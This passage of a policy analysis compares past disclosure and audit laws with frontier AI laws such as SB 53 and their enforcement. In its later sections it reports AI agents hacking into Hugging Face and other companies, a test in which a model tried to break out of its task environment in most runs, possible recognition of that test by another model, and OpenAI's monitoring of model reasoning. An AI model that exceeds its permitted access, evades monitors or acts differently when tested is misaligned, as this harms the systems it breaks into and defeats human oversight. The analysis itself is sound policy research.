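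The true size of that decline is disputed. Factories could estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a factory could report less pollution just by changing its method. In 2006 Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from the agency's own air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always appear in the readings. The first digits of the reported figures for lead and nitric acid also did not follow the pattern found in the monitor readings, which can be a sign that people guessed or invented numbers.

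Real cuts could have had causes other than disclosure, including the limits on hazardous air pollutants that Congress ordered in 1990. And because the headline figures counted pounds, a factory could lower its total by replacing one chemical with a smaller amount of a more poisonous one.

The inventory probably did reduce pollution, given how quickly companies and investors responded, but its own figures can't show by how much. Safety test results from AI developers have a similar weakness. A developer chooses the questions, the tools its model may use and the number of attempts, so a better score may come from changing any of these.

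### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest of these laws to frontier AI regulation. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

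For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two companies with identical software can have different duties depending on how they describe their hiring processes, and each company decides which description fits. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that the law did not apply, or had no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

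The published audits looked reassuring. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that 96% of the impact ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. An employer that published a bad ratio would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

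Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Tools that seemed to pass could often have fallen below the 0.8 line once the researchers accounted for the missing applicants.

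Even a complete audit would have been of limited use to the job applicants it was meant to help. A person who needs a job is unlikely to turn down an employer over an impact ratio, and the law did not let applicants sue. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached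 the agency.

The agency accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained staff, money and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately requires a study of how these tools affect employees. The early results may therefore understate what the law can do once enforced.

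SB 53 avoids the worst of this problem in its framework duty, which applies to companies based on their computing power and revenue, not on how they describe their own decisions. But its incident rule gives developers much the same discretion as the hiring law gives employers.

### Slavery statements and conflict minerals

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. An independent review for the British government in 2019 cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. The government could ask a court to order a company to publish, but had never done so.

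The Dodd-Frank Act similarly requires listed companies to investigate whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products might have financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, estimated that about two thirds of the companies that filed reports for 2014 could not determine which country their minerals came from. The act also required companies to state which products they had not found to be "conflict free", but a federal appeals court struck that requirement down in 2014 because it forced companies to condemn their own products. This left investors to draw their own conclusions from the reports.

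The mine safety rule came from the same act as the conflict minerals rule, and its disclosures reached many of the same investors. Inspectors could count breaches at an American mine, but an electronics company might be many suppliers away from the mine that produced its tantalum. Investors who cared about both subjects therefore had reliable figures only for mine safety.

### Why some laws worked better

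| Disclosure | Comparable measure | Who could punish | How often | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | One letter | Diners | About twice a year | County inspectors | Better scores; effect on illness doubtful |
| Mine safety records | Injuries and citations | Investors | Every quarter, plus notices of serious breaches | Federal inspectors | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
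| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds released | Investors, neighbors, the press | Yearly | Some air monitors | Large reported cuts, partly in doubt |
| New York City hiring audits | Impact ratio, often with missing data | Job seekers, who have little leverage | Yearly | City agency, which found little | Few audits posted |
| UK slavery statements | None | Customers and investors, in theory | Yearly | Very little | Many companies did not comply |

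Five laws are too few to prove a rule, but the more successful ones frequently gave a simple measure to people who could hurt the company and had someone other than the company check the facts. A simple measure was not enough in New York City, because few employers published it and applicants could do little with it.

Simple measures can also do harm. According to Stanford GSB (2005), Leslie warned that grades might not suit a complicated service such as health insurance, where an insurer might chase the best grade even if the criteria were poor. Something similar happened when American states published report cards on heart surgery. A study cited by Ho and colleagues found that the cards left patients worse off overall because hospitals became choosier about whom they treated.

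These laws are also not a fair sample. Economists could study restaurants and mines because inspectors had already collected years of data on them. But the data that help economists also help investors and managers, so the laws that are easiest to evaluate may be the ones most likely to work. Maciá (2023) points out in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* that few empirical studies have tested whether supply chain disclosures put pressure on companies, even though such laws have become common. Research could also understate how often disclosure laws work. If a purchasing manager drops a bad supplier before the yearly statement is due, the law has worked without anyone recording it. Nobody knows what share of disclosure laws change conduct.

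### How frontier AI disclosures compare

The reports that SB 53 requires contain nothing like a letter grade or an injury count. Each developer picks its own tests and can change them from one model to the next, and the results may appear in a system card of more than a hundred pages. The closest thing to a grade so far was xAI's self-imposed limit on how often its models could lie.

Disclosure is more frequent in frontier AI because large developers release models several times a year, and each new or substantially modified model requires a report. This gives readers many chances to notice a pattern, although changing the tests between reports can hide one.

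Outsiders can check some claims in AI disclosures. Once a model is public, researchers can test how easily users get past its safeguards. But they can't test a model that only the company's staff use or see who has access to a model's weights. On those points, AI disclosures are more like a factory's estimate of its own emissions than a restaurant inspection.

The biggest difference is that most AI customers have little selfish reason to compare reports on catastrophic risk. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects his own health, but a bank that chooses the AI developer with the best safeguards against biological weapons is hardly safer from a pandemic, because a terrorist can use another developer's model. Customers have a stronger reason to care about a model that deletes files or breaks into other companies' systems, and a large buyer such as a government could demand evidence about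 those risks before it signs a contract.

Investors have more at stake, since a disaster could ruin a developer. But the harm could far exceed what the company is worth, and shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so even well-informed investors would tolerate more risk than the public should. At a company such as Google or Microsoft, a poor safety result for one model may also matter too little to affect the share price. SB 53 has developers publish their disclosures on their own websites, but if investors behave as they did with mines, they would pay more attention to the same facts in a financial filing.

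Researchers and watchdog groups are the most likely to read the reports closely, and they can explain them to everyone else, but they can't punish a developer themselves. The Midas Project, for example, could publicize xAI's breach of its own limit but couldn't penalize the company.

Employees can do more, because they know which tests their company skipped and skilled AI researchers are expensive to replace. A published promise also gives a safety researcher something specific to quote to an executive who wants to launch early. The frameworks may have the most influence here, but outsiders will rarely see it, because the only outward sign of a successful argument inside a company is a slightly later launch or a slightly better safeguard.

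Officials can also act on the reports, by suing over a broken promise or using the evidence to write a stronger law. But California keeps incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk confidential, so customers, investors and researchers can't react to some of the most important facts. If the officials who receive those reports do nothing, these groups can't act in their place.

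## When enforcement, audits and insiders change what companies do

Factories and food producers had to write their own safety plans long before AI developers did. Researchers have measured whether those plans changed anything, and what difference it made when inspectors, auditors or company staff paid attention to them.

### Plans that cut pollution

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to control their toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk, but the laws did not prescribe the methods or the result. This design, which SB 53 also uses, is called management-based regulation. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants inside and outside those states. Toxic releases fell further at plants subject to the planning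 laws, and these plants were more likely to change their processes to create less waste.

So a law that requires only a plan can change what companies do. The main doubt is that the Toxics Release Inventory data rely on factories' own estimates, and planning may have changed those estimates as well as the pollution itself.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) studied a related group of state programs, which offered factories technical help, training, grants and awards. Some states also charged fees for filing reports and penalized factories that did not file. None of the programs required a factory to pollute less. Among nearly 6,500 factories between 1988 and 2003, the programs reduced yearly releases by 11% to 15%. But the fees and penalties affected only chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If the same holds for AI, a fine will do more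 to get a release report published on time than to keep a company's model weights secure.

Many companies have also adopted environmental management systems, which are internal routines for setting goals, assigning responsibility and checking progress. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) found that most of the larger studies linked these systems to lower pollution. But American car assembly plants with such systems polluted no less than those without. British sites that adopted them kept better records and trained more workers but had no fewer accidents, an example of means–ends decoupling.

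It is also hard to tell what caused an improvement. Louisiana Pacific, a wood products company, set up its system after the Environmental Protection Agency sued it over air pollution, so the lawsuit may have caused both the system and any cleaner air that followed.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese later applied this research to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for fixed rules, so the law should make companies manage their own risks under supervision. They compare this approach to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but protects nobody unless someone holds the other end. They warn that without continuing oversight companies may just "go through the motions" of producing plans, so they want some kind of audit. They also think a tool with a history of causing harm may need a stronger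 leash, such as more frequent monitoring or a requirement that the regulator approve the company's plan. SB 53 has no such provision, so a developer that has broken its framework three times has the same duties as one that never has.

### Frequent inspection and willing companies

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep promises to police themselves, using data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

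Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not, possibly because a company that promises to improve in order to escape a penalty has little reason to follow through once the threat passes. Companies that volunteer have their own reasons to continue, and regular inspections may keep them from neglecting the work when other business is more urgent. The study was observational, so willing companies may also have differed in ways the data did not capture. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's better motives but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

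The leading AI developers meet the second condition fairly well, because they wrote their first frameworks before any law required them. They don't meet the first, at least in California, where no agency inspects them. A developer that writes a framework only because SB 53 now requires one meets neither condition. The finding about poor compliers is also a reason to worry about xAI, which, according to the Midas Project, broke its own published limit within a week.

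### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in most of the world. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

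Yet regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the requirement overturned because the regulator did nothing with the reports.

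Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
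2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

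Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to file such false reports. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules. Different incentives changed how these firms reported, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

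Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. If pollution followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make an average factory cleaner than about 58% of its peers.

Pollution fell most at the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues think this is because Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as having electricity cut off, for factories far above the limit. The owners of those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. If the regulator had kept ignoring the audits, honest reports might have changed nothing.

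The experiment introduced the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Roughly 30% of the factories submitted no audit in each year, and the new rules did not clearly change that share.

Still, this is the strongest evidence that audit design matters, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and had independent pollution readings. It is directly relevant to the audits that Illinois will require. Despite the state's rules on auditor independence, a developer hires its own auditor and can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. With so few large developers to audit, losing one client could cost an auditor a large share of its income.

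Illinois could borrow the Gujarat design before its first audits in 2028 by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a levy on developers, and hiring a second team to repeat one in five of the developer's safety tests without warning. The second team could easily rerun a set of biology questions if the developer kept the exact version of the model it had tested. It would have more trouble checking judgments, such as whether the developer had set its threshold in the right place, because these can't be measured with an instrument the way smokestack emissions can.

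### How a paper policy takes hold from inside

Recoupling can also begin with a company's own staff. *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik's 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country, describes such a case. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal, rule-based way of allocating its budget, but its older officials continued to distribute the money as they saw fit. To produce convincing paperwork, they hired younger specialists with the right training. The specialists were hired to maintain a facade, but they believed in the official method and began to put it into practice as they gained influence.

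Something similar could happen at an AI developer that hires a safety team mainly to reassure the public. The team's members may care more about the framework than the executives who hired them do, and some may eventually run a product division or sit on the committee that approves releases. But they have to stay long enough to gain that power, and frequent reorganizations, like those Ali and colleagues heard about, can set them back.

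Recoupling can also be unpleasant. For another 2010 study, the sociologist Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had officially embraced accountability, but its teachers were used to running their classrooms as they liked. When a new principal began enforcing the standards and monitoring teachers, the teachers experienced it as turmoil because it upset routines they had relied on for years, and they organized against her.

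Researchers at an AI company might react the same way if a compliance officer suddenly insisted on every test in a framework that nobody had taken literally. Their anger would not show whether the framework was good or bad. Some of the routines that the new enforcement disrupted might have been sensible responses to a badly written rule.

Each study follows a single organization, so they show how recoupling can happen but not how often it does. In both cases the policy took effect because someone who believed in it gained authority over daily work.

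### The cost of a real test

Executives also have to consider money. Let *c* be the extra cost of real compliance over paper compliance, *p* the chance that someone outside discovers that the compliance is only on paper, *F* the fine, and *L* the company's other losses if that happens, such as lost customers and legal fees. A company that cares only about money will prefer real compliance when

*c* < *p* × (*F* + *L*)

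OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $20 billion at the end of 2025. A developer with that much revenue takes in about $385 million a week, and California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of its revenue. The leading developers have grown since then. At $50 billion a year, a week's revenue would be about $960 million.

Suppose that a proper biology test would delay the developer's next model by a week, and that a few customers would sign contracts with a rival as a result, permanently costing the company 1% of a week's revenue, or $3.85 million. The $1 million fine should be compared with this loss rather than with the full $385 million, because the company's existing models would continue to sell and most customers would buy the new one a week later.

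California's fine is still too small to deter the company. Even if the company were certain to get caught, it would save $3.85 million by skipping the test and pay $1 million. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for the maximum fine alone to outweigh the cost of the delay.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, any violation | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
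| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| New York's original act, first violation | $10 million | 39% |
| New York's original act, repeat violation | $30 million | 13% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 0.6% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of the delay. If the delay cost the company only 0.1% of a week's revenue, or $385,000, a 39% chance of detection would be enough to deter a violation in California. A prosecutor might also count several violations, for example one for breaking the framework and another for a false statement about it. But few regulators start with the maximum fine, and the European Commission says it prefers dialogue.

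If a delay costs a company $3.85 million and a violation has a 10% chance of being detected, the fine and other losses would have to exceed $38.5 million to deter the violation. California's fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, so more than $37.5 million would have to come from other losses.

### A model of proxy compliance

A company can influence its chance of detection by deciding how much to reveal, but the formula treats that chance as fixed. Burnat and Davidson (2026) include that decision in a mathematical model of a company that sells an AI system to a business customer, in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*.

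The seller first chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to reduce the risk of harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If switching to another supplier would be expensive, the customer monitors less, because evidence of a fault is less useful to someone who can't credibly threaten to leave. Finally, the regulator penalizes harm only if there is evidence.

In this model, the seller makes its system exactly as easy to audit as the customer's purchasing rules require. Once it has secured the sale, any further openness costs money and creates evidence that a regulator could use against it. The seller then reduces risk by an amount *e*, up to the point where no risk is left:

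*e* = (*F* ÷ *k*) × (*H* + *A*)

Here *F* is the scale of the penalty, *k* measures how quickly the cost of reducing risk rises, *H* is the pressure from evidence produced by the seller's openness and the customer's monitoring, and *A* is the pressure from independent audits. Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for cases where the seller meets the visible requirement but reduces risk by less than would be best for society.

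In an example with invented numbers, the chance of harm starts at 60%. If switching suppliers is expensive and there are no independent audits, the seller reduces it to 37%. If switching becomes easy, it falls to 27%. Adding strong audits eliminates it, and audit pressure of about 0.42 on the model's scale would be enough.

The penalty multiplies the audit term, so audits can't make up for a trivial fine. If the penalty in the example were a tenth as large, the necessary audit pressure would rise 14-fold, from 0.42 to about 5.8. This is a problem for Illinois, which combines the strongest audit rule of the three states with a low maximum fine.

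Burnat and Davidson also consider incident reporting. The pressure it adds depends on how many incidents reach the regulator in usable form and what happens to the company afterward. A narrow reporting duty with weak follow-up adds very little, and SB 53's incident rule has both faults. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditing can become proxy compliance when auditor and client both benefit from the appearance of rigor.

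The model fits ordinary commercial AI better than catastrophic risk, because few customers have a selfish reason to monitor catastrophic risk. Making it easier to switch suppliers would therefore help less with the dangers SB 53 addresses. The model also assumes only one seller and leaves out reputation built up over time. It explains well why a company might stop at the required minimum, but its numbers can't be used to predict how much any law would reduce risk.

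### How the AI laws compare

| Condition | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside can look inside the company | Only through an investigation | New office can demand more reports | Auditor, from 2028 | AI Office can demand information and test models |
| Checker is independent of the company | No audit | No audit | Partly, since the developer hires the auditor | Yes, when the AI Office runs the test |
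| Fine alone would cover the one-week delay above | No | No | No | Yes, at the maximum |
| Insiders can speak safely | Safety staff, with a strong rule on proof | No provision in the act | Safety staff, with a weaker rule on proof | Mostly under separate EU law |

The EU meets the most conditions, although the AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. California, where several leading developers are headquartered, depends heavily on insiders and on what companies choose to reveal.

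The Hugging Face intrusion exposed a further weakness in any law that relies on companies to report their own incidents, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI did not notice its agent's days-long hacking until well after others had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A duty to monitor models during internal tests, which OpenAI proposed to California in August, would improve detection more than a shorter reporting deadline would.

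California's whistleblower protection is its best substitute for inspection. A safety researcher who knows that her company skipped a test can report this to the attorney general, and the company takes a risk if it punishes her because it bears a heavy burden of proof. If she uses the anonymous internal channel instead, a large developer must send her monthly updates on its investigation.

The act protects only safety staff. This limit matters little when a company skips a test, because safety staff are the most likely to know about it, but it matters more for other failures. For example, an engineer outside that group might be the first to notice that hundreds of people can copy the model weights. Because the act covers employees, it also appears to leave out contractors and the staff of outside testing organizations. Protected employees still risk being known as troublemakers in an industry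 with few large employers, and they might not regain their colleagues' trust even if they win their jobs back in court.

The states will also need staff who can understand what whistleblowers tell them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The program could make a considerable difference, because an office can't use a complaint about a model's test results if nobody there understands them. Under New York City's hiring law, the responsible agency overlooked most of the potential problems in the audits it reviewed, which shows what can happen without such staff.

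### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, there was no public fine, settlement or lawsuit under SB 53. The attorney general may have opened confidential inquiries.

Officials have been more active under other laws. In January 2026 Bonta's office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images of adults, and possibly minors, that its chatbot Grok had generated. Such images harm identifiable people and anyone can see them, so a regulator can detect the harm without access to the company.

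In response to the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI on August 3, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, opened its own investigation later that month. Alabama has no law like SB 53, so states evidently don't need one to investigate. Members of Congress also demanded records, but Mission Local reports that they had little success.

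SB 53 does not appear to be the main basis for California's investigation of OpenAI. In 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, and he signed a binding agreement with it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, says the agreement includes security commitments and requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He added that he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Shopifreaks does not list SB 53 among these laws.

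Under the agreement, Bonta can use documents and interviews to establish whether the committee reviewed the model and what it decided, without having to prove that the event was a critical safety incident. But he could get these commitments only because OpenAI needed his approval to restructure, and an investigation that relies on the agreement will do little to clarify what other developers owe the public.

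OpenAI would still have violated SB 53 if its published framework promised controls on internal testing that the company did not have, whether or not the intrusion met the law's definition of an incident. The slow start is not unusual for a law that took effect only in January. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would eventually have required audits, and Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that passing it would have allowed the state to start setting them up. An audit might have given investigators an outside record of OpenAI's controls from before the intrusion, though the auditor might have missed the problem.

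### Whether reputation and staff matter more than fines

A defender of the state laws could accept all of this and reply that fines were never likely to be what moved these companies. Their most valuable assets are the trust of large customers and a few thousand researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. In the formula, a customer's reaction is part of *L*, which can be hundreds of times larger than the fine. Pressure from staff works differently because employees may already know that the company skipped a test. It deserves its own term, *S*, which does not depend on outsiders finding out:

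*c* < *p* × (*F* + *L*) + *S*

If skipping the test would make two senior researchers resign, executives might run it even if California regulators could never find out they had skipped it.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion gives the reply some support. In August the company said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, although no regulator had fined it. But it made this announcement after 15 attorneys general had written to it and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when investors can sue over false statements about safety. It is therefore impossible to separate concern for its reputation from fear of the authorities as motives for the decision.

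Reputational pressure also depends on someone detecting the breach. OpenAI's customers could react to the intrusion because Hugging Face had caught it, but they have no way to react if a company quietly skips a test. Even when a breach is known, a company may decide, as xAI apparently did, that it can bear the publicity.

Staff pressure is weakest at the companies that need it most, because they employ fewer people who worry about catastrophic risk. Employees may also own shares whose value depends on the next launch, which gives them a reason not to oppose it. Those who object most strongly may resign, leaving fewer people to object.

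Enforcement, even when the fine is small, can make pressure from customers and staff more effective. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, customers had no authoritative way to tell whether OpenAI had broken its framework. A public finding by the attorney general would have given them one. It would also have given OpenAI's safety staff something to cite the next time an executive proposed a convenient reading of the framework.

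## Development decisions since the AI laws took effect

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. In that time, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic postponed its next model. But neither company gave SB 53 as the reason, and there were several other pressures to slow development.

### What developers published

SB 53 could add little at the first step, publishing a framework, because the main developers already had one. OpenAI's dates from December 2023, and xAI published its full version a month before Governor Newsom signed the law.

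| Developer | Before January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023; system cards | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before SB 53 took effect; public risk reports |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework from 2023; system cards | Preparedness Framework still in use; disputed safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex; public updates on its Astra model before release |
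| Google | Frontier Safety Framework from 2024; model reports | Report with Gemini 3.1 Pro; an older model's evaluations cited for the updated Deep Think |

The law firm ZwillGen expected SB 53 to make large developers update their existing protocols and combine them into one framework. Anthropic's compliance framework fits that prediction, and it is the clearest effect of the law so far, because Anthropic said it wrote the document to meet SB 53 and similar laws. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its voluntary policy, and they contain more than California requires.

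Some important facts still reached the public by other routes. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, and Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Supporters of the law could reply that it was meant to hold developers to their safety commitments, not to produce new documents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency partly for this reason. The test would then be whether companies now keep promises they might otherwise have broken, which is much harder to observe than whether they publish new documents.

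### What the state has received

The summaries of internal-use risk are the closest thing SB 53 has to regular evidence about procedures. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight large developers. If each had used the default three-month schedule, the state would have received between 15 and 24 summaries by the end of September. The actual number could legally be lower, because a developer may choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and neither the state nor the companies appear to have disclosed how many exist.

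According to Mission Local, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the legislative hearing on August 10, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which analyzed the bill before it passed. Her remark shows that a legislator who knew the law well and could question state officials about it still couldn't tell whether companies were complying. It isn't evidence that they were breaking the law.

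OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity by its agents in May, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. If OpenAI sent a summary covering the spring, that summary might therefore be the only official record of what the company thought its internal risks were at the time.

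The public knows more about OpenAI's monitoring because the company described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before the intrusion, OpenAI concentrated on the activities it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or evaluation in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated systems check a model's reasoning and actions and escalate anything suspicious. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI attributes this substantial change in procedure to the intrusion and to the growing abilities of its models.

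### OpenAI's pauses

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security rules. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until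 August 28.

OpenAI wrote that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The best argument that SB 53 contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow Astra is that the law requires companies to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If OpenAI relies on that framework to comply with SB 53, continuing without slowing down would have broken state law as well as a promise. OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex.

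But Astra's rating can't have caused the first pause, which began before it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 30 Sam Altman had said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's accounts of the pauses cite the incident, Astra's test results and the framework, but no statute. This omission is only weak evidence that the law played no part, since a company under investigation has good reason not to announce what it thinks the law requires.

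In February, OpenAI interpreted an unclear rule in the way that let it release GPT-5.3-Codex, but in August it treated an unresolved test as though Astra had crossed the threshold. SB 53 was in force both times, so the law alone can't explain the difference. The intrusion and a more dangerous model can explain it, although the February dispute may also have made OpenAI more careful about its own wording.

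European law is a possible cause because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, five days before the Astra announcement, and European fines are much larger than California's. However, the first pause came before those powers took effect, and nothing in OpenAI's statements suggests that European law was a factor.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI researchers, had also called for a slowdown in a signed letter. In late September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to ABC News. Staff appear to have changed the release date directly, though how much authority they had is unclear from the company's account.

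Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in early August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). On monitoring, at least, OpenAI acted before lawmakers did. It described its new monitoring system on August 18 and three days later asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation. If the legislature agrees, a legal duty will again be based on a company's existing practice.

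The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI paused the first time because of the intrusion and the second time because of Astra's test results. SB 53 may have made it riskier to ignore the framework, but OpenAI would probably have paused without the law.

Some evidence suggests that the delay was useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test modeled on the intrusion, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Astra may have recognized it as a test. The safeguards OpenAI added during the delay also explain only part of Astra's better behavior, which came from changes throughout its training.

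### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would use the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a "higher standard of safety" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

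Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones. Constantin (2026) describes all three changes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

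SB 53 is unlikely to have caused the delay. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the act deals mainly with deployment. Nothing in the act governs when a company may start pretraining. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

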